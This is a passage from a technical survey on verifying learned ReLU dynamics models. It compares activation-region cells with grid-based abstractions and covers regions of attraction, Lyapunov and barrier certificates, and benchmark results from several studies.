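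| System | Fixed points | Regions visited | Success, direct training | Success, shrinking | Fixed points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 5 | 23% | 82% | 99% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 7 | 3% | 49% | 96% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 9 | 3% | 8% | 81% |
| Dadras | 5 | 6 | 0% | 15% | 22% |

The sixth region in the Dadras model contains no fixed point but helps guide trajectories between the others. Having the right number of regions doesn't guarantee the right dynamics, since most of the fixed points in the Dadras models are in the wrong places. The shrunken networks also generally reproduce the attractor less accurately than the ten-ReLU networks they came from, but more accurately than small networks trained directly.

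*A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz, 2026) removes all the ReLUs from a forecasting model that combines several almost-linear networks, without losing accuracy. The simplified model still divides the state space, because at each step it looks up the recorded state nearest to the current one and uses that state and its successor to compute the next state. Each recorded state that has a successor gets its own polyhedral cell, so the model has about as many cells as the recording has time steps.

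### Observed transitions are not a sound graph

Tamura and Tanaka's transition graphs contain only the regions and moves that occurred on a trajectory they generated. Such a graph describes typical behaviour well, but a safety proof can't rely on it. For example, the tent map's trajectory from 0.2 ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.8, so it never moves from the right region to itself. The observed graph therefore lacks that edge, even though the map sends 0.6 to 0.8 and both points are in the right region.

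Making the graph sound for the network takes little computation. A network with three ReLUs has eight regions, so 64 linear programs, one for each ordered pair of regions, find all the edges. Ten ReLUs give 1,024 regions and about a million pairs, which would take about 17 minutes at a millisecond each. The sound graph must include regions that the recorded trajectory never entered. For example, if the trajectory of a Chua model with three ReLUs entered only five of the eight regions, the graph must also include the other three. The graph also needs either a bounded domain for the hidden variables or a node for everything outside that domain.

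Soundness is harder to establish for the real system. The measurements contain no successor values for the hidden variables, so the definition of ε doesn't apply directly. One would first have to specify which hidden values correspond to each real state, then bound the error in both the measured and the hidden entries.

A good statistical fit can't replace such a bound. In *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026) started with almost-linear networks that reproduced the Lorenz system well and trained them further to assign higher probability to short stretches of data. The networks' fit to held-out data improved, but their long-run behaviour got worse. They became too stable and lost much of the Lorenz system's chaos.

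### Merging regions that are only similar

An alternative to training a small network is to merge the regions of an accurate one after training. Cheng, Na and Li (2026) do this in *REALM* to make predictions easier to explain. They train a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate a deeper one, group its activation patterns into 10 to 150 clusters called regimes, and fit one linear model per regime. Their data are tables and images, not trajectories, but the drawback of merging is still easy to see.

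On a task of predicting hourly bicycle rentals, the deep network has a root mean square error of 89.5 rentals and the wide one 90.4. Merging the wide network's regions into 50 regimes raises the error to 142.3. A single linear model for all the data has an error of 203.5. On California house prices, with 150 regimes, the error rises from 0.525 to 0.608. In both cases, nearly all of the increase in error comes from merging rather than from switching to a simpler network.

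Cheng and colleagues make the final prediction by averaging the regimes' linear models, using weights that depend on the activation pattern. Each activation region therefore gets a different affine function, so the number of exact cells may not fall at all. Using only the most likely regime would leave one affine map per regime, but predictions would jump at the boundaries between regimes. A regime can also consist of scattered pieces, because regions with similar patterns need not form a convex set.

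REALM provides no bound on the error, but one is easy to compute for a ReLU dynamics model. If a merged cell uses the map Kx + k, then f(x) − (Kx + k) is affine on each original region inside the cell, so two linear programs per state variable find its largest and smallest values. The largest absolute value over all these regions is the cell's error εₘ. Adding a disturbance of up to εₘ in each coordinate makes the merged model sound for the network. For the 248 regions of the van der Pol model, this takes 992 linear programs and no SMT solver. A proof about the real system must also account for the network's own error.

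The disturbance can remove the information that a proof needs. The map g, which equals 0.5x for positive x and 0.25x for negative x, keeps negative states negative. The best single affine map for its two regions on [−1, 1] is 0.375x + 0.0625, with an error of at most 0.0625. With that error included as a disturbance, the merged map can send −0.1 anywhere between −0.0375 and 0.0875, so the proof that negative states stay negative fails even if one splits the cell at zero again. Merging also requires the full list of original regions, so it makes the graph smaller but does not reduce the work of enumerating regions.

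### Penalising regions during training

Another option is to add a penalty for having many regions to the training loss. The region count itself is unsuitable because it is a whole number that most small changes to the weights don't alter, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Edwards and colleagues faced the same difficulty with step functions.

A penalty can act on individual neurons instead. If a neuron's input ranges from l to u over the domain, the neuron switches only if l is negative and u is positive. Penalising the smaller of −l and u pushes such neurons towards being always on or always off. In a network with two state variables and one hidden layer, stopping 10 of 40 neurons from switching reduces the maximum number of regions from 821 to 466.

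Training can also penalise the change in slope where a neuron switches, but this removes a boundary only if the change becomes exactly zero. This is also true of Tamura and Tanaka's retraining method. Halfway through, a chosen ReLU still has a slope of 1 on one side and 1/2 on the other, and its boundary disappears only when both slopes are 1. Still, when the change in slope is smaller, the two regions can be merged with less disturbance.

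Neither penalty affects soundness, because it influences which weights training finds, and the regions and edges of the finished network are as exact as those of any other. The lost accuracy is included in ε, which has to cover the worst error in the domain. A penalty that barely changes the average test error may still increase ε considerably, so its strength should depend on the certified bound.

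## Learned systems analysed region by region

Vincent and Schwager have used activation regions to analyse a learned oscillator, a pendulum with a motor and an aircraft that steers by camera. They store a set of states as a list of polyhedra and use each region's affine map to compute exactly which states lead into that set, without building a transition graph. The set is never enlarged to fill whole cells, so spurious paths can't arise. But the lists can become very long, and a new start or bad set usually needs a new computation, whereas one transition graph can serve for many.

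### Growing a region of attraction

A region of attraction is a set of states whose trajectories all converge to the same stable fixed point. Vincent and Schwager compute one in five steps:

1. List the activation regions and their maps Cx + d.
2. In each region, solve x = Cx + d. A unique solution that lies inside the region is a fixed point.
3. Check whether every eigenvalue of C has magnitude below 1. If so, the fixed point is stable.
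4. Find a small polytope around the fixed point that lies inside the region and that the map sends into itself. Every trajectory that starts in this seed converges.
5. Compute the preimage of the seed, then the preimage of the result, and so on.

For example, the network f(x) = ½ReLU(x + 4) + (3/2)ReLU(x − 1) − 2 has two regions on [−4, 2]. It equals x/2 up to x = 1 and 2x − 3/2 above it, so it has a stable fixed point at 0 and an unstable one at 1.5. From the seed [−0.5, 0.5], the first three preimages are [−1, 1], [−2, 1.25] and [−4, 1.375]. The upper end approaches 1.5 with each step, as expected, because states above 1.5 move away from it.

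A transition graph with the cells [−4, 1] and (1, 2] proves less, because it can't show that any state above 1 converges. The lower cell maps into itself, but the upper cell has edges to both cells and to the outside.

### The oscillator and the invertibility test

Trajectories of the van der Pol oscillator approach a closed loop. In reversed time, they move away from the loop, and those that start inside it converge to the origin. The loop is therefore the edge of the true region of attraction, which isn't convex. The learned model has a stable fixed point near the origin, and Vincent and Schwager compute its region of attraction for 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 steps. The computed regions fill more of the true loop as the number of steps increases. Comparing them with the loop is only a visual check on the model's accuracy, and the proof applies to the network alone.

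For ten steps, searching all 33,946 regions took 16 minutes. A search that moved only between neighbouring regions known to meet the preimage visited 2,735 regions and took one minute.

The shorter search finds the whole preimage only if the preimage is connected, which is guaranteed if the target is connected and the model is a homeomorphism. To test whether the model is a homeomorphism, Vincent and Schwager use a theorem from the 1970s. In each region, they compute the determinant of the top-left r × r block of C, for r = 1 up to n. The model is a homeomorphism if, for each r, these determinants are nonzero and have the same sign in every region. With two state variables, the test checks the signs of the top-left entry and the full determinant in each region. A composition of homeomorphisms is also a homeomorphism, so checking the 248 one-step maps is enough for any number of steps.

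Neighbouring maps agree on their shared face, so if their full determinants have opposite signs, the model folds the state space along that face, as the tent map does at 1/2. Equal signs rule out folds, but a map without folds can still wrap the plane twice around a point. The condition on the smaller blocks excludes such wrapping.

The test can also reject invertible maps, such as a quarter turn of the plane, whose matrix (0, −1; 1, 0) has a zero in the top-left corner.

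Vincent and Schwager were surprised that several of their networks passed without any special training. The networks probably passed because they approximate differential equations over short time steps. Running such an equation forward for a fixed time is always reversible, and the state hardly changes over a short step, so the matrices C should be close to the identity, for which all these determinants are 1.

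A mistake about connectedness would do little harm here. Every state the search finds leads to the seed, so a missed piece makes the computed region of attraction smaller but never wrong. If the search instead worked backwards from a bad set, a missed piece could leave an unsafe start state undetected.

### The pendulum

The pendulum model takes a torque as input, so the question is which states the motor can keep under control. A set is control invariant if every state in it has an allowed torque that keeps the next state in the set. The pendulum has a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, and its motor can apply up to 5 newton-metres, about half the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Vincent and Schwager also forbid the pendulum to swing through the hanging position.

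MPT3, a Matlab toolbox for piecewise affine systems, takes the model's 217 regions as input. It starts with all states in the domain and repeatedly keeps only those from which some torque leads back into the current set. Each round computes a preimage in the three-dimensional space of angle, speed and torque, then eliminates the torque by projection. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is control invariant. This computation is not guaranteed to end in general, but here it ended after 61 steps and 10 hours.

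The result consists of 958 polyhedra in three separate pieces. In the middle piece, the motor can keep the pendulum from swinging all the way down. In the two outer pieces, it is too weak to bring the pendulum back upright but can still stop it from passing through the hanging position.

A graph can only include or exclude whole cells, whereas the set computation can split a cell and keep just the states that have a suitable torque.

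### An aircraft that taxis by camera

The taxiing aircraft is the largest of these systems. Its state has only two variables, the distance p from the runway's centreline and the heading error θ, but its controller steers using images from a camera on the wing. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) shrink these images to 8 × 16 grey pixels, but the input still has 128 dimensions. No known formula describes which pixel patterns look like a runway.

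They therefore train a second network, the generator, to produce the image that belongs to a given state. The first version is convolutional and is trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. A plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons then learns to imitate it. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input makes a single network, in which the pixels are intermediate values. Its inputs are the state and two extra numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.

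Vincent and Schwager adapt this system. They drop the extra numbers, so each state produces exactly one image, and add a third ReLU network that learns the aircraft's motion over a fifth of a second. Together, the three networks map a state to the next state, so the regions divide the two-dimensional state space rather than the space of images.

The domain with p within 5 metres and θ within 15 degrees contains 93,298 regions, which took 44 hours to list. Newer software would probably need minutes, since Hyperlyve listed the 280,217 regions of a related benchmark network in 78 seconds. The model is a homeomorphism with three fixed points, two stable and one unstable, so an aircraft it describes may settle into either of two steady states.

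Vincent and Schwager then grew a region of attraction around each stable fixed point for 51 steps, about ten seconds of taxiing. They applied the one-step model repeatedly instead of chaining 51 copies of it, searched only connected sets, and merged polyhedra after every step. The final sets contain 13,805 polyhedra. The result was valid after every step, so they could stop at any of them. They estimate that searching for a Lyapunov function with one large linear program, an established alternative, would need about 400,000 variables here. Earlier methods for finding regions of attraction had handled piecewise affine systems with around a thousand regions.

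Katz and colleagues use a transition graph for the same task, with 16,384 boxes as nodes. Their analysis covers the full width of the runway, uses the aircraft's actual equations of motion and accounts for every image the generator makes as the extra numbers vary between −0.8 and 0.8. They prove that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a small enough heading error stays on the runway and ends up near the centre. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so they also measure how far each training image is from the nearest generated one. Vincent and Schwager's sets are exact, but their system is narrower. It has one image per state, a learned model of the motion and a domain that stops 5 metres short of the runway's edges.

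A comparison by Cai and colleagues separates the graph's losses from the network's. All three of their methods use a grid of the same size and start from the same set of states:

| Method | Boxes still reachable in the long run |
|---|---|
| Bounds on the steering command, then on the motion | 661 |
| Exact network analysis joined to the motion, one step at a time | 383 |
| The same, two steps at a time | 240 |

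The second method bounds only the nonlinear motion and computes the network's outputs exactly. Its final set is still 60% larger than the third method's, because it rounds up to whole boxes after every step instead of every second step.

For a car that brakes for an obstacle, the networks are too large for exact analysis, so Cai and colleagues use interval bounds. With one step per edge, the rounding prevents them from proving any state safe, even when the car is 60 metres from the obstacle and barely moving. In a twentieth of a second, such a car covers a tiny part of a box that is 0.6 metres wide. But some states in the box still cross into the next one, so the graph has a path that moves one box closer at every step until the car hits the obstacle. With two steps per edge, they prove 384 of the 10,000 boxes safe, and with three steps they prove 2,669.

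### Collision advice from a single network

Region-based search can also test a single network without following the system over time. Vincent and Schwager take four of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and ask whether any of them can report that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. RPM computes, region by region, the set of inputs that produce this advice, and stops at the first one it finds. The times are in seconds on one core:

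| Network | Result | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1,7 | unsafe | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| N1,8 | unsafe | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| N3,8 | safe | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| N5,6 | safe | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

The face-lattice method also computes exact sets, but layer by layer, so it can't stop early. On the two unsafe networks, RPM was at least 70 times faster than any other tool. It took only 0.01 seconds, so it must have met a bad input within its first few regions, and random testing might have found one quickly too. On the two safe networks, RPM had to visit every region and took about twice as long as the face-lattice method, but it was still faster than the general-purpose verifiers Reluplex and Marabou.

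### Lyapunov functions with few regions

In Hyperlyve's stability proofs, the regions belong to a certificate instead of the dynamics. The system has known, smooth equations in continuous time, sometimes including a neural controller, and f(x) is the state's rate of change. Yarbrough and colleagues train a ReLU network V to be a Lyapunov function for it. Hyperlyve lists the regions of V and checks that

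- V is zero at the equilibrium,
- V is positive at every other corner of every region, which makes it positive everywhere else because it is affine in between, and
- V decreases along trajectories inside every region.

On a region where V(x) = a·x + b, its rate of change along a trajectory is a·f(x). The network contributes only the constant vector a to this expression, so only f remains to be bounded. Hyperlyve encloses the region in a box, computes a linear upper bound on a·f(x), tightens it with linear programs over the region, and splits the box if the result is still inconclusive. It checks each region separately, regardless of where trajectories go next, so it needs no transition graph or reachable sets.

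Yarbrough and colleagues compare this with giving the whole domain to α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the top two tools in a 2026 competition for neural network verifiers. Both competitors ran on a data-centre GPU, while Hyperlyve used a 64-core processor. The table gives times in seconds for valid Lyapunov functions:

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
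| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz (non-chaotic setting) | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143.2 |
| Epidemic on 5 nodes | 5 | 139.7 | over 1 hour | 3.2 |
| Epidemic on 7 to 10 nodes | 7–10 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2–3.3 |

Region counts help to explain the pattern. The Lyapunov functions for the larger epidemics have three layers of eight neurons and only 100 to 200 regions. The function for the Lorenz system has around 10,000, and Vibecheck was faster on it. Hyperlyve also has a large advantage when a candidate fails only in one small area. For a nearly correct function on the robot arm, it found the single bad region in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN needed 53 minutes and Vibecheck ran out of time. For an early candidate on the Lorenz system, all three tools found a violation within about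 two seconds, but Hyperlyve went on to find 221 in under 12 seconds, which gives the next round of training more counterexamples.

The proofs have two gaps. First, rounding errors force Hyperlyve to skip a box that extends 10⁻⁶ in each direction from the equilibrium. Second, a decreasing V doesn't keep a trajectory inside the domain. Convergence therefore follows only for states in a set V(x) ≤ c that lies entirely inside the domain, unless something else keeps trajectories inside the domain. In the epidemic model, trajectories stay inside because each variable is a share between 0 and 1.

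An earlier version of Hyperlyve handled many more regions. Wayment and colleagues used it to check a function with four inputs, one layer of 80 neurons and 876,655 regions. The check took 25 minutes, while α,β-CROWN reached no verdict in two hours. That version searched each region for the largest value of a·f(x) by sampling, which is guaranteed to find it only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Its positive verdicts are therefore weaker than those of the current version, which uses proven bounds.

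These results are good evidence that fixing a network's activation pattern makes a hard verification problem easier, even when a nonlinear f remains. They give little indication of how quickly a learned dynamics model could be analysed. Whoever trains a certificate can choose a small network and retrain it until it passes, but a dynamics model needs enough regions to model the system accurately. If f were itself a ReLU network, a·f(x) would be affine wherever a region of V overlaps a region of f. Each check would then be a single linear program, but every overlap would need its own check.

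### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety under weaker conditions than a Lyapunov function must meet. It is a function h such that the set S where h(x) ≥ 0 contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and no trajectory leaves S. In continuous time, a trajectory can leave S only through the boundary, where h(x) = 0, so checking that none leaves can skip the activation regions of h that the boundary doesn't cross, which are most of them.

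*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an exact test. A region where h(x) = w·x + b passes if w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every state in it with h(x) = 0. In the plane, the boundary of S consists of straight segments, one for each region it crosses, and a region passes if the flow does not point outwards anywhere on its segment. The paper proves that no trajectory leaves S if and only if every region on the boundary passes. An earlier method also had to check every combination of regions that meet at a boundary point, up to 2^k − 1 combinations for k regions.

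The search begins with one start state and one bad state. It repeatedly halves the line segment between them to find where h changes sign, then follows the boundary from region to region through shared faces. It finds every relevant region if the boundary is connected.

Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates for systems with two to six state variables and proved 17 correct and 7 wrong. The earlier method could confirm only five, all for systems with two state variables, and it can't prove a certificate wrong. Their tests took from 4 seconds, for 32 neurons and two state variables, to almost 9 hours, for 24 neurons and six state variables.

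Runs can be long even when the dynamics are linear. For the one linear system among the four, the flow condition needs only a linear program in each region, but a certificate with 48 neurons and four state variables still took 2.8 hours. A single layer of that size creates at most 213,053 regions, and Hyperlyve lists thousands of regions per second on its larger machine, so a faster search could probably shorten these runs considerably.

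The boundary shortcut doesn't carry over directly to discrete-time models, because a trajectory can jump out of S without landing on its boundary. In general, one must check every region that overlaps S. But if the invertibility test shows that the model is a homeomorphism, and S is bounded and has no holes, then the model maps S onto the set enclosed by the image of S's boundary. If the image of the boundary lies in S, so does the image of the rest of S, and checking the boundary is enough.

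## Whether exact cells make up for their number

The case for using activation regions as cells rests on four premises:

1. A grid has to be fine because a verifier can only bound the network on each box, and the bounds are tight only on small boxes.
2. The network is exactly affine on a region but not on a box.
3. A network has fewer regions than a sufficiently fine grid has boxes.
4. Exact dynamics are worth having even though the network only approximates the real system.

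All four may hold for a small network with two state variables, but each fails for many other models.

### Bounding error and the spread of states

The bounding error on a box comes from undecided neurons, which are on in one part of the box and off in another. If such a neuron's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the tightest linear upper bound on its output is the straight line that rises from 0 at l to u at u. This line is furthest from the true output at an input of 0, where it is too high by −lu/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the range u − l. One undecided neuron therefore adds little error, but the errors of many neurons add up, even where their effects on the output cancel. Yarbrough and colleagues argue similarly that, for Lyapunov functions, bounds over a whole domain loosen quickly and force a verifier to split the domain many times.

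The number of undecided neurons depends on the width of the boxes. If a grid has k intervals per axis, a random straight line that crosses a square domain crosses any given box with probability 1/k, the ratio of the two perimeters. In more dimensions, the probability is the ratio of average widths, which is also 1/k. If N neurons switch along such lines, the average box has N/k undecided neurons. With 500 neurons and 20 intervals per axis, this is 25 per box, so bounding error could well be what forces the grid to be finer. With 40 neurons and 200 intervals, about four boxes in five have no undecided neurons and so no bounding error.

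A grid may also have to be fine because a node doesn't specify where in its cell the state is, and exact dynamics don't change that. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, prove a lower bound on the number of cells that any partition needs for a given accuracy, even if every edge is correct. They treat an abstraction as lossy compression, in which the start cell encodes a trajectory and the graph's paths from that cell are the decoded message. To measure accuracy, they take the path that strays furthest from the true trajectory for each start state, then average its squared distance over the time steps and over all start states.

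The model f(x) = x on [0, 1] has a single region. With k equal cells, the square root of this average is about 0.76/k, so an accuracy of 0.01 requires 77 cells. The doubling map, which sends x to 2x and drops the whole-number part, has two affine pieces. For ten-state trajectories of this map and the same accuracy, the limit is about 10,400 cells, and the true minimum is about 14,000. The tent map stretches distances by the same factor, so it needs roughly as many cells despite having only two regions. For trajectories of a fixed length, the limit also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

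Bounding error can still matter a lot in practice. In Cai and colleagues' comparison for the taxiing aircraft, tighter bounds and two steps per edge ruled out similar shares of the boxes that had seemed reachable.

### Boxes that are exact already

A box that lies inside one region is also an exact cell, and a verifier can recognise one without a linear program. Over a box with centre c and side widths h₁, …, hₙ, the affine function a·x + β takes values within ½(|a₁|h₁ + ⋯ + |aₙ|hₙ) of a·c + β. The verifier can compute this range for each neuron's input, in layer order. If no range contains zero, each neuron is either active throughout the box or inactive throughout it, so the network has one known affine map there.

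With two state variables and one hidden layer, the number of boxes that fail this test has a simple upper bound. Each neuron switches on or off along a straight line. On a k × k grid, that line crosses each of the 2(k − 1) interior grid lines at most once and enters a new box only when it crosses one, so it passes through at most 2k − 1 of the k² boxes. On a 200 × 200 grid, the lines of 40 neurons cross at most 40 × 399 = 15,960 of the 40,000 boxes, so at least 60% of the boxes are exact. If the lines are random, the expected share of exact boxes with N neurons is (1 − 1/k)^N, which is 82% here.

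The guarantee fails on coarse grids. In *Piercing the chessboard*, Ambrus, Bárány and colleagues (2021) show that k − 1 lines can cut every box of a k × k grid when k is at least 3. They place k − 2 parallel lines close to the diagonal direction, one box apart, and use one more line to cut the four boxes that remain in two opposite corners. Forty neurons can therefore leave a 41 × 41 grid without any exact box, although 40 random lines would leave 37% of the boxes uncut on average. Ambrus and colleagues also prove that 0.7k or fewer lines cannot cut every box of a large grid.

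Depth also weakens the guarantee, because boundaries in later layers bend and can cross the same grid line repeatedly. In the folding construction with two layers of 20 neurons, the first layer makes 100 squares, each 20 boxes wide on a 200 × 200 grid. The boundary of one second-layer neuron can cross up to 39 boxes in each square, or 3,900 in all, so the boundaries of all 20 neurons could together cross every box. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such folding. The learned van der Pol model has 248 regions, about as many as 22 straight lines make, and 22 lines cross at most 22% of the boxes.

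Bárány and Frankl (2020), in *Cells in the box and a hyperplane*, find that a hyperplane can cross about Vₙk^(n−1) of the kⁿ boxes in a fine grid with n state variables and k intervals per axis. The constant Vₙ is 2 for two dimensions, 9/4 for three and 8/3 for four, and it grows roughly like √(6n/π). The share of boxes that one hyperplane can cross is therefore about Vₙ/k, which rises slowly with n, but the number of boxes grows much faster. For a network with 40 neurons in one layer and two state variables, a grid needs 160 intervals per axis, or 25,600 boxes, to guarantee that half the boxes are exact, while the network has at most 821 regions. With four state variables, the grid needs about 213 intervals per axis, or 2 billion boxes, and the network has at most 102,091 regions. With eight, the grid needs about 310 intervals per axis, or nearly 10²⁰ boxes, and the network has at most about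 100 million regions.

Exact boxes are common on any grid that is fine compared with the number of neurons. Cutting the remaining boxes along the neurons' boundaries makes them exact with fewer cells than refining the grid would need. On the 200 × 200 grid with 40 neurons in one layer, cutting turns the 40,000 boxes into at most 56,740 exact cells, an increase of at most 42%.

### Regions and boxes counted

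The table compares the N^n/n! estimate for the number of regions with the k^n boxes of a grid:

| State variables | Regions, 40 neurons | Regions, 100 neurons | Regions, 1,000 neurons | Boxes, k = 10 | Boxes, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 107,000 | 4.2 million | 42 billion | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 8 | 163 million | 248 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 100 million | 10¹⁶ |

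The network has as many regions as the grid has boxes when N is 1.4k for two state variables, 2.2k for four and 3.8k for eight. With fewer neurons, it has fewer regions than the grid has boxes. Dividing by n! lowers the number of regions more as n grows, because N^n/n! is roughly (2.7N/n)^n. But a model with more state variables usually needs more neurons, and if N grows in proportion to n, this advantage stops growing.

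A user can choose k but not the number of regions. Doubling the width of every box divides the number of boxes by 2^n, and the coarser graph is still sound. Regions are harder to coarsen because merging two with different affine maps loses exactness. The aircraft taxiing model of Vincent and Schwager has 93,298 regions, about as many cells as a 305 × 305 grid. Katz and colleagues used 16,384 boxes to prove a related system safe on a wider domain. The van der Pol model has 248 regions, fewer than the 256 boxes of a 16 × 16 grid, which would be coarse for most purposes.

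The number of regions is also a poor measure of their usefulness, because their sizes vary so much. If the boundaries are random lines in the plane, the region that contains a random state is on average nearly five times as large as the average region. A few large regions then cover much of the domain and contain states that are far apart, while many small ones add nodes to the graph but cover very little. Cheng and colleagues note that a trained network can give nearly every data point its own activation pattern, and so its own region.

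Activation regions are small where many neurons switch, which may not be where a proof needs small cells. With a grid, the user can choose where to make the boxes small. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) proves that every incrementally stable system has abstractions whose error bound is tight in areas of interest and looser elsewhere.

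### Exact cells of an inexact model

A proof about the real system has to allow for the network's error ε as well as any bounding error β. Exact cells reduce the total from ε + β to ε. If β is a tenth of ε, they remove only one eleventh of the total.

Exact cells also describe the real system no more accurately than other affine pieces of the same size. Suppose the real dynamics are a function r of one state variable, with a second derivative of at most M in absolute value. A straight line joins the points on the graph of r at a and b, where b − a = h. At any x between a and b, the line differs from r by at most M(x − a)(b − x)/2. The product (x − a)(b − x) is at most h²/4, so the error is at most Mh²/8.

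For the logistic map, M = 8, so interpolation over k equal intervals gives an error of 1/k², twice that of the best fit. A network with ten affine pieces, and so ten exact cells, can therefore model the map to within 0.01, while one with 1,000 pieces can reach an error of one millionth but has 1,000 exact cells. A verifier could instead divide the larger network's domain into ten intervals and interpolate between their endpoints, which again gives ten cells and an error of about 0.01.

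For a given accuracy, the affine pieces have to go either into the network during training or into the partition afterwards. If they go into the network, training can place them where r curves most, and the verifier doesn't have to bound the network. The advantage of putting them into the partition is that one accurate network can be used for many safety questions, each with its own cells.

The formula also shows why exactness matters less on small cells. On an interval of width h where the slope is s, the successors spread over about sh, and the gap between the best pair of parallel linear bounds is at most Mh²/8. For the logistic map near x = 1/4, the slope is 2, so an interval of width 0.01 has successors spread over 0.02 and a gap of 0.0001. Halving the interval halves the spread but quarters the gap. A verifier that bounds a large network neuron by neuron will usually produce a wider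 gap, so exact cells can still help.

An experiment by Edwards and colleagues shows how much the model error can matter even when the cells are exact. They ran their affine abstraction of the second non-Lipschitz benchmark ten times with one error bound for the whole domain, and ten times with a separate bound for each region. The separate bounds cut the average error from 0.14 to 0.07 and took about two seconds longer to certify. SpaceEx computed the reachable states in six of the ten runs with separate bounds, compared with three of the ten with a single bound. The improvement came entirely from a smaller disturbance, although the samples are small and the averages cover only the successful runs.

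Exactness can also make paths easier to check, even when ε is not small. One linear program can check whether any trajectory follows a given path of exact cells, even if each step includes a disturbance. On a path of boxes with undecided neurons, the same check may need many linear programs.

### The closest published comparison

No published study appears to compare a region-based and a grid-based finite abstraction of the same learned model. The closest is the comparison by Abate and colleagues between trained ReLU networks and meshes of equal simplices. Their mesh bounds follow the Mh²/8 rule closely. Halving the width of the simplices divides the error by four, which takes four times as many cells with two state variables and eight times as many with three. Extending this pattern gives the number of mesh cells that would match each network's average error:

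| Benchmark | State variables | Regions (average) | Certified error (average) | Mesh cells for the same error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 9 | 0.11 | about 100 |
| Jet engine | 2 | 61 | 0.058 | about 180 |
| Exponential | 2 | 9 | 0.29 | about 380 |
| Exponential | 2 | 75 | 0.15 | about 730 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 27 | 0.27 | about 1,150 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 236 | 0.18 | about 2,100 |

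On the steam governor, a small network's 27 regions match more than 1,000 simplices. This advantage shrinks as the networks grow, from a factor of about 43 to 9 on that benchmark and from 11 to 3 on the jet engine. As before, part of the advantage comes from bounding the mesh's error more loosely.

The comparison supports training a small network and using its regions as cells. It provides little evidence about a large, already trained network, because the mesh and the ReLU network are two approximations of the equations, not two partitions of one model. It also measures approximation error, not how many safety questions can be answered using each partition.

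A direct test on the van der Pol model would be to build one graph on its 248 regions and another on a 16 × 16 grid, compute the edges of both exactly, and count how many pairs of start and bad sets can be proved safe with each graph. At about a millisecond per linear program, this would take minutes.

### Which partition suits which model

Regions are most attractive when a model has few of them compared with the number of cells the proof needs. This is typical of networks with a few dozen neurons and two or three state variables. The verifier can then start with the regions and split them where the proof fails, without ever having to bound the network.

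A grid suits wide networks better than activation regions do, because adding neurons creates more regions but no more boxes. Extra neurons do make each box take longer to bound, and may make the bounds looser. Adams and colleagues build abstractions of noisy models with up to five hidden layers and hundreds of neurons per layer, using convex relaxations to bound the network on each box and refining the boxes adaptively. By the N^n/n! estimate, a network with five layers of 100 neurons would have about 125,000 activation regions with two state variables and 2.6 billion with four.

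For strongly contracting models, a third kind of partition may be better than either. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer use the shells between level sets of a Lyapunov function V as cells, which resemble the slices of Ding and colleagues but are not cut further. Suppose that V halves at each step and that all states lie within a distance r of the equilibrium. Ten shells and one central cell then reduce the average error over a long trajectory to r/16 or less, whatever the number of state variables. These cells reflect how trajectories approach the equilibrium and need not follow any neuron's boundary. A verifier must find V first, but activation regions can help with that.

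Strongly expanding models need very small cells, as the doubling map shows. If these cells far outnumber the activation regions, the choice between exact cells and a plain grid makes little difference. Cutting such a fine grid along the neurons' boundaries adds few cells but barely improves precision, because the remaining imprecision comes almost entirely from the spread of states.

### Splitting on neurons only where needed

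A graph can have exact edges even if its cells are not exact. To test for an edge from box B to box D, a verifier can divide B into pieces along its undecided neurons and run the usual linear program on each piece. The edge exists if at least one program finds a state that moves into D. B stays a single node, so the graph doesn't grow. On the 200 × 200 grid with 40 neurons, the boxes have at most 1.4 pieces each on average, so exact edges require only about 40% more linear programs than if every box were exact.

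On coarser grids with wide networks, dividing every box could take far too long. A box with 25 undecided first-layer neurons can have 326 pieces with two state variables and 15,276 with four. A verifier can avoid most of this work by splitting only where a loose bound might affect the proof:

1. Start with a coarse grid and find the undecided neurons in each box.
2. Compute the edges, using linear bounds for the undecided neurons.
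3. Search for a path from a start cell to a bad cell. If there is none, the model is safe.
4. Test each edge on the path exactly by splitting on undecided neurons. Remove any edge that no state follows, and return to step 3 if any edge was removed.
5. If every edge is real, check whether any trajectory follows the whole path. If one does and its first and last states lie in the start and bad sets, the model is unsafe. Otherwise, split a cell on the path, update its edges and return to step 3.

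Step 4 removes bounding error and step 5 reduces the spread of states, so the verifier deals with each problem only where it occurs. The cuts in step 5 can follow a preimage, the start set or the bad set, and needn't follow the network's boundaries. Like any refinement method, the procedure may never finish.

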